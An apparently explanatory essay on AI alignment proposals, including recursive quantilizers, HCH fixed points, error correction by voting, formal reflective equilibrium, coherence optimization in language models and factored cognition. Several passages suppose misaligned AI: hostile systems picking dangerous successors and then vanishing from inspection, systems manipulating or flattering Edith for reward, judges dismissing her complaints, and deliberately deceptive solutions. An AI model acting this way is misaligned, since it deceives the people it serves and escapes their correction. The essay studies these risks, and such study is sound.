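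Suppose Edith calls the idea of a live-in carer weird. A system that learns from her needs a rule for working out what she meant. Designers who can't write down her values can have a machine learn them, but then they have to specify how it learns. It could learn that too, from examples of good and bad interpretation, but it would need another rule for learning from those examples. Demski thinks that each step helps but that none produces a rule we would be happy for a machine to maximise. He therefore wants a system that can learn at all these levels together. People can comment on only a few levels, so what the system learns at one has to carry over to the others. For instance, a preference for simple explanations is useful at almost every level.

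He also wants people to be able to criticise how a system reached its answer. A system might advise Edith to stay at home because it expects her to reward flattery. The advice could still be right, and a good mark for it would then reinforce the bad reasoning. Leaving these criticisms to a separate supervisor inside the system would not be enough, because the supervisor's own reasoning might be bad and nothing would correct it.

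Children learning to talk are Demski's main evidence that learning without a perfect standard is possible. The speech they hear contains mistakes and nobody can state all the rules of grammar, yet nearly every child succeeds. Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, objected that language has no single correct usage, since journalism and fiction follow standards that often conflict. Children still learn from imperfect teachers, but if values, like language, have no single correct form, a system could interpret Edith's feedback very well and still find several standards behind it.

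### What a quantilizer guarantees

An AI told to find the care plan with the fewest falls might keep Edith sedated in bed all day. That plan would get the top score, because the scoring rule leaves out everything else she cares about. A quantilizer makes such a choice unlikely even if nobody has noticed the omission. It needs:

- S, a trusted distribution, which is a way of drawing options at random that rarely produces a catastrophe (for example, drawing from the plans that experienced carers might write);
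- V, a scoring rule;
- q, the fraction of options to keep.

The quantilizer ranks the options in S by V, discards all but the top q, and draws one of the remaining options at random.

Suppose a plan drawn from S is catastrophic with probability c. In the worst case, V ranks every catastrophic plan in the top fraction. Discarding the other plans makes each remaining one 1/q times as likely as before, so:

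risk of catastrophe ≤ c ÷ q

If c = 0.000001 and q = 0.01, the risk is at most 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Suppose there are a million equally likely plans, one of which is to sedate Edith. The top 1 per cent contains 10,000 plans. Even if sedation ranks first, the quantilizer will choose it on average only once in 10,000 draws, while a system that always picks the highest-scoring plan would choose it every time.

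The bound holds however bad V is, which is why Demski thought quantilizers suited a world without perfect scoring rules. But the resulting plan is less impressive, because the system picks a typical member of the carers' best 1 per cent. Setting q to one in a million would get the single best plan, but c ÷ q would then equal 1, and the bound would guarantee nothing. The bound also depends on c, so somebody has to establish that S is as safe as that value implies.

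### Systems that choose the next judges

Demski applies the quantilizer to whole AI systems. Each option is a question-answering system, which can answer an ordinary question such as where Edith should live. It can also propose a trusted distribution over question-answering systems, and a rule for scoring them. *Recursive Quantilizers II*, which Demski posted in December 2020, describes an ideal process with unlimited computing power:

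1. People supply a first trusted distribution, S₀, and a first scoring rule, V₀. Quantilizing with these gives a new distribution over systems, D₁.
2. The process draws two systems, A and B, independently from D₁. A supplies the next trusted distribution and B supplies the next scoring rule. Quantilizing with those gives D₂.
3. Two systems from D₂ do the same to give D₃, and so on.

In symbols, with Q for the quantilizer:

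D₁ = Q(S₀, V₀)

Dₙ₊₁ = Q(A's trusted distribution, B's scoring rule), with A and B drawn from Dₙ

The process ends when another round would not change the distribution. People can then draw a system from it and ask about Edith. Demski had no firm view on whether to keep the fraction q fixed or have another system propose it.

A and B each have two predecessors of their own, so the process forms a tree. A system from D₄ has two predecessors from D₃, four from D₂ and eight from D₁. Each system's judge comes from a separate branch of the tree, and may spot mistakes that the system would miss in its own work. This should catch a mistake that one branch made by accident. But all the branches start from the same S₀ and V₀, so if V₀ favours systems that ignore Edith's privacy, the judges will probably ignore it too.

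The scheme replaced a version in *Learning Normativity* that searched directly for a fixed point, a distribution the process would reproduce. Demski saw that there would be "lots of crazy fixed points" and proposed using the starting distribution to choose among them. Malicious starting systems could then select innocent-looking but dangerous successors and disappear from the distribution, so anyone inspecting the final result would find the damage without the systems that had caused it. That version also permanently set its response to each piece of feedback, so a better understanding of Edith could not change how it interpreted her earlier comments.

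### Literal at first, less literal later

Under the revised scheme, V₀ naively applies people's feedback to the first systems. It might turn Edith's explicit ratings into a score and ignore everything else she says. Later scoring rules also have access to her comments and the circumstances in which she made them.

Suppose Edith rates 50 answers, ten of them while hungry, and gives all ten low marks. V₀ gives these marks full weight. The systems it selects have also learned from many examples of human conversation, and may have learned that hungry people judge harshly. The rules they propose can therefore give those ten marks less weight.

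Suppose people discover that later systems are discounting every low mark Edith gives, hungry or not. They can add feedback against this, and V₀ will then rule out such systems in the first round. They can also add feedback against systems that fail to penalise others for doing it. Demski concludes that human feedback "always has total control to shape the ultimate result", even though later judges may reinterpret all of it. People do have control in the sense that they can change where the process starts. But to use it they have to notice that something has gone wrong, and a judge that has learned to dismiss Edith's complaints may be good at explaining why it dismisses them.

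The feedback has to cover reasoning as well as answers. Demski's proposed data include a large collection of questions with human answers, which would teach the systems most of what they know about the world. People would also examine the code of many systems, and individual steps as a system runs, and label each as acceptable or bad. Some of these examples could be constructed to show bad behaviour.

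Critics doubted that people could supply enough of this feedback. In the discussion below the post, one asked what would happen if humans could not give useful feedback beyond the fifth level. Demski answered that much advice applies at every level, such as how to reason about probabilities or avoid manipulating people. Where human memory is the limit, the system should reason as if it had received the feedback that people with more working memory would have given. This is a sensible aim, but it makes the scheme depend again on what an improved human would say.

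The same critic asked whether a fixed rule might be good enough. One common rule assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Demski objected that a powerful system using this rule would conclude that people most value whatever they do most often, and would be wrong wherever mistakes are more common than good choices. If most people in Edith's position put off seeing a doctor, the system would infer that they prefer to. The critic agreed that the rule would eventually fail, but expected people to notice and replace it as AI improved. Demski thought that people would eventually want to automate the work of replacing rules. He also thought that a system only slightly smarter than any human could do subtle, lasting harm if its values were somewhat wrong, for example by steering alignment research in a bad direction. They therefore disagreed largely about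 whether people would notice the failure in time.

### The trainable version

Nobody can run the ideal process, so Demski adapts iterated amplification, with a quantilizer in place of the person consulting copies of the model:

1. Quantilize with the people's S₀ and V₀.
2. Train a model to generate systems like those the quantilizer selects.
3. Draw two systems from this model, take a trusted distribution from one and a scoring rule from the other, and quantilize again.
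4. Train the model on the new selection and return to step 3.

With perfect distillation, Demski says, this would reach the same end point as the ideal process.

In amplification, Edith makes the decisions at every stage. Demski accepts that this may be safer, but it may also limit the system to what she can achieve by splitting up questions. His scheme starts by imitating people's answers, then tries to remove any flaws people point out in human reasoning. It might use concepts no human has, provided a chain of judges that starts from human judgement approves of the reasoning. Demski argues that if no such chain could approve, no robustly aligned method could use those concepts either. This argument depends on the chain staying true to human judgement, because a judge that has drifted from what people want might approve of almost anything.

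The training data cannot all be ready at the start, since people need to see what the systems do before they can correct it. This creates a danger that the ideal process doesn't have. With very little human data, further rounds will probably produce nonsense, because the systems don't know enough to pursue anything coherent. A moderate amount may be worse, because although the systems may still produce nonsense or happen to get on the right track, there is also a high risk that they become very capable and hostile. With enough data, Demski expects the process to produce aligned systems however many rounds follow.

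Suppose designers run 20 rounds on Edith's first 50 ratings, and only then ask for her views on privacy. The current judges interpret her new comments. If they already attribute her objections to cameras solely to confusion, another thousand objections may only reinforce that interpretation. Demski recommends collecting a lot of feedback between rounds, especially early on, and often restarting the training from scratch so that the naive V₀ also interprets the new feedback. Nobody knows how many rounds are safe for a given amount of data. He would prefer an engineering solution, such as training the system to seek the result it would have reached if it had started with all its current information.

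### Risk from one round to the next

By the end of the post, Demski suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. A quantilizer limits the risk of a single choice, but this scheme makes a choice in every round. In the example above, each round has a risk of at most 0.0001. Over 1,000 rounds, the bounds add up to 0.1, and over 10,000 rounds they add up to 1, which guarantees nothing. The true risk could be far lower, but the c ÷ q argument doesn't prove that.

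Demski's possible reply is that the judges improve. If each round nearly always produces better scoring rules and safer distributions, later judges can recognise catastrophes that earlier ones could only avoid by not optimising very hard. The risk would then shrink from round to round, and even an endless series might have a small total. If every round halved the bound, the sum would be:

0.0001 + 0.00005 + 0.000025 + … = 0.0002

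The total depends heavily on how much each round lowers the bound. If each round cut it by only 1 per cent, the total would be 0.01, and with a cut of 0.1 per cent it would be 0.1 again. Demski had no argument that better scoring rules and distributions would reduce the risk enough.

A commenter on the post suggests continuing the process only if it can find a new system that beats all earlier ones in several respects, perhaps including having half the risk of catastrophe. But the earlier systems would have to estimate that risk. If none of them counts permanent sedation as a catastrophe, the estimated risk could halve every round while the real chance of sedation stayed the same. The commenter concedes that one bad estimate in the chain could be a catastrophe.

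Poor judges can also do damage without directly causing a catastrophe. A bad scoring rule selects a bad system, which then supplies the rule or the distribution for another round. In Demski's account, either input can spoil the result if it is poor enough. If a system turns out poor whenever either of its two predecessors was, a small share of poor systems roughly doubles each round, as errors do in amplification when each answer relies on two from the level below. Selection must then remove more than half of the poor systems each round for their share to fall. Demski thinks good enough judges could do this, and the process would then tend to correct its own errors. The trusted distribution must start the process in this self-correcting state, and random choices must not later push it out of that state.

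The system might also correct itself towards the wrong values. Demski expects that for every system that fits people's feedback and leads to better versions of their values, there are many that fit the feedback badly but are just as self-consistent. A system that cares only about preventing falls could choose judges that also care only about that, and those judges would find nothing to correct.

This can make the original guarantee useless. Suppose one in a million systems drawn from S₀ has the values people want, while 50 in a million consistently pursue something else with disastrous results. To single out the good one, the quantilizer needs q = 0.000001. But c is 0.00005, so c ÷ q is 50, and a bound of 50 on a probability rules out nothing. The trusted distribution would have to exclude most of the bad systems before the quantilizer made its choice, so people would already have done much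 of the selection.

One suggested remedy is to start with a system that people trust and sample only small variations on it. Good systems then need not be common, as long as small changes to a good one are rarely catastrophic. It is hard to say which changes count as small. Two systems might give identical answers about Edith's care and almost identical scoring rules, except that one rule favours successors that reverse her values. To catch this, the designers would have to compare the systems' successors, and perhaps their successors' successors, and each extra comparison makes it harder to sample suitable variations.

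Demski also worried about consistency over time. Each round rebuilds the standard of good reasoning from the principles developed in the previous round, and nothing ensures that successive versions are consistent with each other. Someone might be able to offer the system a series of bets that each looked fair to the judges at the time but together guaranteed a loss. Jérémy's review raised a similar doubt about any system that accepts criticism of its own reasoning. Such a system depends heavily on its initial assumptions, and two such systems might examine themselves with equal care and still reach different conclusions about what people's feedback means.

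### From better judges to trust

In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), Demski again argues for learning at every level, but no longer relies on quantilizers. One of the paper's arguments is about recovering from human error. Designers usually intend a scoring rule as a rough guide to what is good, but a machine that maximises the rule treats it as exact. If the machine can learn at every level, people can correct this mistake at whichever level they made it.

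In the discussion there, Demski explained why ordinary probability theory doesn't supply such a system. The system's hypotheses would have to include claims about which hypotheses are trustworthy, so its confidence in a hypothesis could depend partly on what that hypothesis implies about itself. New evidence would change its confidence in some hypotheses, which would change how much it trusted the hypotheses they count for or against. Demski called it "quite unclear" how to do this consistently.

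In a later post in the sequence *Pointing at Normativity*, which begins with the 2020 agenda, Demski calls for a system in which people can correct any part, including how it decides which feedback to believe. People can't do this with a system that learns only from rewards. Such a system may come to treat anything rewarded as good, even when it got the reward by manipulating Edith, and no further reward can correct that mistake.

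By late 2024, when he wrote *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski was studying when one agent can trust another. In the simplest case, an agent can modify itself, and the question is which of its properties it will choose to keep. A safety rule gives people little reason to trust an AI that would delete it at the first opportunity. Recursive quantilizers raise the same question, since they rely on good judges choosing successors that are at least as good. Demski still called the mild optimisation of imperfect goals "a critical safety tool" and wanted to find out when agents that use it would keep using it. He also wanted to drop the usual assumption that the people an AI learns from know their own values.

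At the time, Demski knew of nobody else still working on this approach, and thought its results were a long way from giving practical advice that wasn't obvious. *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training programme MATS, describes the same plan. He starts with the problem of an agent trusting itself, which he calls already difficult, and hopes to work up to the question of when humans can justifiably trust AI.

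## Whether repeated refinement settles on an answer

Each of these schemes repeats a step, and most of them depend on the repetition settling on an acceptable result. Demski's process ends when another round would change nothing. Christiano's Arbital recipe aims for a set of answers J that equals R[J], the answers a person gives with J's help. Here R is an operator, a rule that takes one complete set of answers and returns another. Hubinger similarly describes amplification as training a model M towards the point where M = Amp(M), the answers of a person helped by M.

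A fixed point of the operator is a set of answers that another round of refinement leaves unchanged. An operator may have no fixed points or many. Even if one exists, repeated refinement may never reach it, and the answers may still be bad if it does.

### No resting place, or too many

If Edith distrusts her copies so much that she always contradicts them, refinement never settles on an answer. When someone asks whether she should move to the care home, she says yes if her copy says no, and no if it says yes. Her answer changes every round, so there is no fixed point.

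A fixed point is easier to guarantee with scores than with yes-or-no answers. If a rule turns scores between 0 and 1 into scores between 0 and 1 without sudden jumps, it has at least one fixed point, because its graph must somewhere meet the line on which the new score equals the old. Repeated refinement may still fail to reach it. For example, if the contrary Edith turns a score s into 1 − s, the only fixed point is 0.5, but if she starts at 0.2, she alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

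An Edith who repeats whatever her copy says has the opposite problem, because every possible answer, including nonsense, is a fixed point. This is why the unlimited definition of HCH, the tree of simulated humans, doesn't determine what the tree would say. A subtler case is an answer so persuasive that anyone who reads it passes it on. Everyone in an infinite tree could be repeating it because their copies repeat it, although nobody in the tree thought of it.

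A limit on depth removes this ambiguity. The proof is by induction, and it assumes that H always gives the same answer when the question and the replies are the same:

1. HCH₀(q) is H's answer without help, so every question has exactly one answer at depth 0.
2. Suppose every question has exactly one answer at depth n. At depth n + 1, H then receives exactly one reply to each sub-question, and so gives exactly one answer.
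3. Every question therefore has exactly one answer at every finite depth.

With a depth of four, if each Edith just repeats her copy's answer, the question passes down to someone who has no copy to ask, and that person's unaided answer comes back up unchanged. The tree adds nothing to that answer, but the result is definite. A persuasive falsehood can still spread through a limited tree, but only after somebody in the tree writes it.

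The answer may still depend on the depth the designers choose. If the contrary Edith says yes on her own, she says no at depth 1, yes at depth 2 and no at depth 3. Going deeper gives a better approximation of a final answer only if the answers stop changing.

Designers could also let chance end the recursion. If every question has a 10 per cent chance of going to someone who must answer alone, a single line of questions has less than a 1 per cent chance of continuing past 44 levels. But if everyone who is allowed to ask for help sends out ten questions, an average of nine recipients can each send out ten more, and the resulting tree may grow without end. To ensure that the tree ends, the chance of having to answer alone would need to be at least 90 per cent. Designers could avoid this problem by drawing one random depth for the whole tree, or by letting people ask only questions smaller than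 the one they received, provided that questions can't keep getting smaller for ever.

### When every start leads to the same place

A condition called contraction settles existence, uniqueness and convergence together. An operator is a contraction if one round always brings any two sets of answers closer together, by at least a fixed proportion:

d(R[J], R[K]) ≤ k × d(J, K), with k less than 1

If there is a single number k below 1 such that a round of refinement always reduces the distance between any two sets of answers to at most k times its previous value, there cannot be two different fixed points. The distance can be measured in ways such as the largest gap between their scores on any question. A round leaves a fixed point unchanged, so the distance between two of them would not shrink. Banach's fixed-point theorem adds that, for scores like these, a fixed point does exist and repeated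 rounds approach it from any start. After n rounds, the distance to it is at most kⁿ times the original distance.

For example, a simulated Edith scores the plan to stay in her house. Each round keeps 75 per cent of her last score and adds 25 per cent of the true score, 0.6:

new score = 0.75 × old score + 0.25 × 0.6

Here k is 0.75. Her scores approach 0.6 whether she starts at 0.2 or at 1. If every round also adds a bias of 0.02, perhaps because the material she reads is slightly too positive about living alone, the fixed point moves to (0.15 + 0.02) ÷ 0.25 = 0.68.

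| Rounds completed | Score without bias | Score with bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.320 |
| 5 | 0.505 | 0.566 |
| 10 | 0.577 | 0.653 |
| 20 | 0.599 | 0.678 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.680 |

Both columns level off in the same way, so convergence is not evidence of correctness. Someone who saw only the second column would have no reason to suspect that it was approaching the wrong number. Rerunning the process from a different starting score wouldn't reveal the error either, since every start leads to 0.68.

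Repeated refinement multiplies the bias of a single round by 1 ÷ (1 − k), which is four in this case. If each round instead kept 95 per cent of the old score, the factor would be 20, and the same bias of 0.02 would raise the limit from 0.6 to 1. A smaller k would amplify the bias less, but each round would also build less on earlier ones. At k = 0, every round would start afresh, so repeating it would be pointless.

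The example also makes the generous assumption that every round receives a share of the true score. In a real scheme, that share would have to come from something Edith notices or works out afresh. Theorems about operators cannot establish whether there is a true score for her to find, because that is a question about human values.

Nobody has shown that a person consulting copies of themselves is a contraction, and there are ordinary reasons to doubt it. Edith would give up three years of life to stay at home if she can manage her own day, and none if she can't. If she goes by whichever is more likely, her answer drops from three years to none when a helper's estimate that she will manage falls from 51 to 49 per cent. A small change in the helper's answer has caused a large change in hers, which can't happen in a contraction.

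### Rare failures in a long process

A bias shifts every round slightly. Other failures are rare but ruin everything after them, such as a copy of Edith who misreads a table and passes on the opposite of what it shows. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of such a failure, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 steps all succeed is:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004 per cent

Demski's quantilizers face the same problem over many rounds.

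Engineers deal with unreliable parts by duplicating them. Three independent answerers could take every step, with the majority answer going forward. A step then fails only if at least two of them fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance that all 1,000 steps succeed rises to about 74 per cent, or about 99 per cent with five answerers per step. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a short technical note, describes a system called MAKER that completed a million steps without an error by taking votes among separate samples from a language model. MAKER worked on tasks where a program could verify the results exactly, and according to the note, repeated checks only help if their mistakes are sufficiently unrelated.

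Copies of one person are unlikely to make independent mistakes. If each Edith still fails 1 per cent of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from blind spots that make all three fail together, the chance of completing 1,000 steps falls from 74 to about 29 per cent. Adding more copies can't raise it above about 37 per cent (0.999^1000), because voting can't correct a mistake that every copy makes. If the copies share all their failures, voting doesn't help, and the chance returns to 0.004 per cent.

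Averages can also hide individual questions that Edith nearly always gets wrong. If she misjudges her daughter's motives 90 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three independent Ediths will be wrong 97 per cent of the time. Voting makes her less reliable on this question, even though it makes her more reliable in general. An adversary who could choose the questions would choose ones she usually gets wrong.

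Value judgements pose a further difficulty for majority voting, because good answers may not match. Three people who multiply two numbers correctly will write the same figure, but three Ediths who each draft a care plan will write three different plans, all of which may be good. Suppose there are 99 good plans and one terrible one, and each Edith picks a plan at random. If they can't recognise one another's good plans, they have no basis for a majority vote, and the terrible plan is still chosen 1 per cent of the time. For this case, Christiano proposes that three agents discuss the problem, each suggest an action, and then vote for every suggestion they approve of. That can reduce the risk if good agents are better than chance at spotting bad suggestions. It works less well if the bad agent is much cleverer than the other two, since it may win the discussion.

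### Starting points and the order of events

Repeated voting is itself an operator, and a good illustration of how much can depend on the start. If each answerer is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability:

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

Each further round takes a majority of three majorities from the round before, using new independent answerers each time. The probability of a right answer has three fixed points, 0, 0.5 and 1. If each answerer is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right 57 per cent of the time after one round, 61 per cent after two, 66 per cent after three and more than 99.9 per cent after eight. If each answerer is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority gets worse at the same rate and is almost always wrong after eight rounds.

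A fixed point's basin of attraction is the range of starting points that lead to it. Christiano has argued that good behaviour in AI systems has a broad basin because of corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people and helping them to make it. A corrigible AI that slightly misunderstands Edith's values knows that she would want its successor to understand them better, so it helps to build one that does. Small errors would then shrink from one generation to the next, and designers would not need to get her values exactly right at the start.

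This would work only if the system could tell which changes Edith would regard as improvements. Christiano thinks this is fairly easy to predict, at least for obvious matters such as lying to her or ignoring an off switch. Each generation must also remove more error than it introduces. If each generation removes half of the existing error and adds 0.1 of new error, the total settles at 0.2, which is satisfactory only if 0.2 is still inside the basin. Finally, no single step may take the system out of the basin. Christiano accepts that some small changes to a mind would do this, but relies on the likely changes being of a different kind.

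The first of these is the least certain. Training can only correct errors that somebody can measure, and a system's motives are much harder to measure than its answers. An AI might gradually come to help Edith because she praises it, without changing what it does for her. Nothing would then correct the drift until its old and new motives called for different actions. People also cannot easily check that they have started inside the basin. In the voting example, 45 and 55 per cent are hard to tell apart without a large sample of questions whose right answers are known, and no such sample exists for considered values.

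The order of events matters too, even with a rule as simple as the one above. Suppose Edith's new score is 75 per cent her old score and 25 per cent the score suggested by whatever she reads next. She starts at 0.5 and reads her hospital diary, which suggests a score of 1 for staying at home, and a letter from her worried daughter, which suggests 0. If she reads the diary first, her score goes to 0.625 and then to 0.469. If she reads the letter first, it goes to 0.375 and then to 0.531. An AI that keeps her at home only when her final score is above 0.5 would do so if she read the letter first, but not if she read the diary first.

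### Simulations of reflective equilibrium

A person reaches reflective equilibrium by adjusting their judgements and principles to each other until they no longer conflict. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the judgements are the views the person actually holds, and the principles are proposed representations of those views. Philosophers have studied this process for decades, but most of their accounts have been too vague to show whether it ends.

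Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the process into rules that a computer can follow. A person has a set of commitments C and a theory T, which is a set of principles. The quality of the pair is:

Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory's consequences match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when many consequences follow from few principles, and faithfulness is higher when the person keeps their initial commitments. The three weights add up to 1. The process first picks the theory that gives the highest Z for the current commitments, then the commitments that give the highest Z for that theory, and alternates until neither changes.

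Refinement always stops, because there are finitely many combinations of commitments and theories and no step can lower Z. But it may stop at a combination that is not the best available, because each step changes only the commitments or only the theory, and an improvement may require changing both at once. Of 500 simulations with random initial commitments, 95 per cent ended at a combination with the highest possible Z, as did 88 per cent of simulations that varied the weights instead.

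One of their examples has two best endings. Applied to Edith, it might begin with five commitments: she may go out alone, she may refuse a carer, she should have a button to call for help, her daughter may lock the cooker at night, and the bathroom needs rails. Two principles are available. "Edith decides how she lives" implies the first three commitments and rules out locking the cooker. "Edith's safety comes first" implies the last three and rules out refusing a carer. The commitments don't contradict one another, but neither principle fits all five.

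In the run that the paper describes, the first theory combines the equivalent of the safety principle with going out alone. Edith then gives up her right to refuse a carer, since the theory rules it out. Next, the theory loses its separate principle about going out, because it is simpler without it. Edith then gives up her commitment about going out too, and nothing changes after that. At the first step, however, a theory that combined her right to decide with the bathroom rails would have scored equally well. The program chose between the two at random, and the other choice could have ended with Edith allowed to refuse a carer and nobody allowed to lock her cooker. Both endings are perfectly coherent and have the highest possible Z.

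The weights in this example were 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and only 0.1 for faithfulness, which is partly why Edith gives up her commitments so readily. Beisbart and colleagues point out that whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative, as critics say, or removes contradictions, as supporters expect, depends on the weights. A designer who used such a process to define an AI's goal would have to choose the weights, and that choice would partly determine the resulting values.

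The high success rates may not carry over to other cases. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants over a much wider range of conditions. They drew no general conclusion about how well any version performs, because the results depended too heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences.

Agreement between people is even harder to reach. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated communities in which every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how members deliberated, the communities rarely converged on a small number of equilibria. In these models, replacing Edith with another thoughtful person could change the final answer even if both processes settle.

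### Coherence in language models

Models with a handful of sentences are much simpler than a simulated human who can write anything. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to language models and propose it as "a principled model of reflection in both humans and AIs". They wanted to explain why language models sometimes become more accurate without outside feedback, for example by debating with themselves or learning from their own answers. They argue that these methods search, exactly or approximately, for answers that make one another predictable.

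Let π be a complete set of answers, one for each question. Its coherence is:

χ(π) = the sum, over all questions n, of log₂ P(answer n, given answers 1 to n − 1)

P is the probability the language model assigns to an answer given the earlier ones. The total is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the better the answers fit together.

In the paper's example, someone says which sauce they like on burgers and on fries. With one of its probabilities filled in, the model gives 0.3 to mayonnaise on both, 0.165 to each of the four combinations without mayonnaise, and 0.01 to each of the four with mayonnaise on only one. For burgers alone, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise, at 0.34 against 0.32. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, with a coherence of −1.74 against −2.60 for mustard and ketchup.

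Searching every combination of answers is impossible with more than a few questions, so the process changes one answer at a time. In each round, it picks a question at random, removes its answer, and draws a new one based on all the others. A number β controls how strongly the draw favours likely answers. By the convergence theorem, as the number of rounds grows without limit, the share of rounds spent on any set of answers π becomes proportional to 2^(β × χ(π)). The answers may keep changing, but these long-run shares are unique and don't depend on the starting answers.

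The theorem requires that every set of answers be reachable from every other by changing one answer at a time. In the sauce example, if the mixed combinations had a probability of zero instead of 0.01, a process that began with mustard and ketchup could never reach mayonnaise, so the starting point would decide the outcome. The theorem also requires that the order of the questions not affect the total. This condition holds for ideal probabilistic reasoning, but only approximately for real language models, which are sensitive to the order of their examples. It would fail for the Edith whose score depended on whether she read the diary or the letter first.

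The process may also need an unrealistic number of rounds. It spends about 30 per cent of its time on mayonnaise for both at β = 1, and 99 per cent at β = 10. But if the process is at mustard and ketchup and redraws the burger sauce, the chance of getting mayonnaise is about 3 per cent at β = 1 and about one in three trillion at β = 10. A stronger preference for coherence can therefore make the starting point matter for longer in practice. For this reason, the researchers keep β moderate and say that their theorem does not guarantee a fast search.

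### What coherence has to do with being right

Convergence says nothing about accuracy, so Qiu and colleagues add a guarantee that does. It applies to a set of answers chosen for its accuracy on N questions with known right answers, minus a penalty for incoherence. Except with probability δ, the share of all questions that it answers correctly is at least:

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) ÷ N), where G = −2χ(π*) + log₂ e

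Here π* is the set of true answers, and log₂ e is about 1.44. If there are 10,000 known answers, the true answers have a coherence of −100, and δ is 1 per cent, the formula guarantees an accuracy of about 80 per cent. If the true answers have a coherence of −5,000, because the model gives them a low probability, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

The paper's main theorem compares the possible sources of P and shows that, in the worst cases, a lower bound on accuracy is highest when P is as close as possible to the process that generates true answers. The researchers argue that a language model trained on a vast amount of text is the best available approximation of that process. They add that the method with the best lower bound may not be the best method, and that they haven't compared theirs with the alternatives. They only conjecture that pursuing coherence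 alone, as their experiments do, gives the same result as the combined rule with known answers.

For school mathematics, the theory fits reasonably well. The team ran a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for 40 rounds on sets of 100 word problems, and repeated this 100 times. With the best setting, accuracy rose from an average of 25 per cent to a peak of 46 per cent, typically around round 20, then fell to 36 per cent by the end. The peak is somewhat overstated because it uses each run's best round, but accuracy on separate problems also rose, from roughly 30 to 40 per cent, so the improvement was real. Early versions, which drew new answers using only the current ones, sometimes collapsed into a narrow set of bad answers. The researchers fixed this by basing half of the draws on the original starting material.

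Checking for coherence also exposed some deliberate errors. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems, along with solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. A tiny judge model rated the deceptive solutions as more plausible when it assessed them one at a time, but when it compared solutions to related problems, the honest ones supported one another more. The researchers don't know whether this would work on deception that nobody had requested.

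In a longer run, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific and four emotional questions, and the process revised its answers for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, despite outnumbering them three to one. By the end, the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The team chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly, and two others gave less consistent results. Still, a simulated Edith who reflected for thousands of rounds might become more coherent in the same way, with one mood spreading to all her answers.

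The suggested remedy is to stop when accuracy or readability begins to fall. In the mathematics experiment, that would have meant stopping at about round 20, which the researchers could identify because they had the right answers. Nobody could track accuracy this way for Edith's values, because there would be no right answers to check against. The designers could watch for signs such as strange language, but the process could go wrong even if the language stayed normal.

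One objection is that such a process might settle on a coherent conspiracy theory. The paper replies that most false systems would conflict with the many facts a language model has already learned. The truth doesn't have to be the most likely answer to every question, but it must be more coherent overall than a typical set of answers from the model. Otherwise, the process may settle on a coherent set of false answers. The paper leaves open whether the available evidence is enough to identify a single best equilibrium.

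Their moral example is slavery. They argue that defending it became untenable because it clashed with the idea of universal human rights. But people could also have removed the clash by giving up the idea of rights. Coherence required people to change something, but they needed another reason to give up slavery rather than rights.

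## Whether a hard value judgement can be broken into parts

Even if the process converges, it will be of little use if the simulated humans can't do their share of the work. Each person in the tree may work for only an hour and knows little beyond the question they received. The scheme therefore relies on the idea that hard questions can be broken into small ones, which researchers call factored cognition.

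The assumption has three parts. Let q be any question that the scheme must answer, and let a session be the time one person gets:

1. Someone who sees only q can either answer it within a session or write smaller questions, q₁ to qₖ. They may choose the later ones after reading replies to the earlier ones.
2. After a manageable number of levels, every line of smaller questions ends in one that somebody can answer alone.
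3. Someone who sees only q and the replies can combine them, within a session, into the answer that one person would have reached with the whole problem in mind.

In symbols:

A(q) = C(q, A(q₁), …, A(qₖ)) = A*(q)

A is the tree's answer, C is the step that combines the replies, and A* is the considered judgement of one person who has all the material and enough time. The first equals sign only describes how a tree works, while the second means that splitting the question loses nothing.

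*Solving math problems by relay*, an account of a 2018 experiment by the research organisation Ought, adds a strict test for the pieces, which counts a sub-task as self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing what the larger task is. Someone solving part of a physics problem, for example, need not know that it concerns physics. Most real teams divide their work less strictly, because everyone knows what they are making.

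HCH and iterated amplification need the assumption in its strong form. Recursive reward modelling needs it only for judging work, so an agent may write a novel by any method as long as its helpers can divide up the evaluation. A chain such as QACI needs a much weaker form, because Edith has a whole day, can read whatever her earlier sessions saved, and only has to make some progress that she can write down. Christiano's 2012 definition hardly needs the assumption, because one person goes on thinking without a break.

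### An unfamiliar creature

Suppose divers find a pale, slow animal in a flooded quarry that a town wants to drain. Nobody has seen anything like it. The town asks the simulated Edith whether the creature's suffering counts, and her tree might begin like this:

- Does the creature's suffering count, and how much?
  - Can it suffer?
    - Does it have nerves, or something that does their work?
    - What does it do after an injury?
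  - What makes suffering count?
    - Why does a dog's suffering count?
    - Would that reason apply to an animal with no memory?
  - How much should it count against what people want?
    - What would the town lose by leaving the quarry flooded?
    - How have people weighed animals' pain against such losses before?

Some of these questions can be answered just as well separately. A zoologist can look for nerves and an accountant can estimate the town's losses without knowing why they were asked.

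The Edith who receives the question about dogs has never heard of the creature. She remembers a dog she once owned and replies that its pain counted because it looked to her for help. Another Edith watches a week of recordings and reports that the creature moves away from heat and avoids the place afterwards. The Edith at the top reads both replies and concludes that the creature does not count because it looks to nobody for help.

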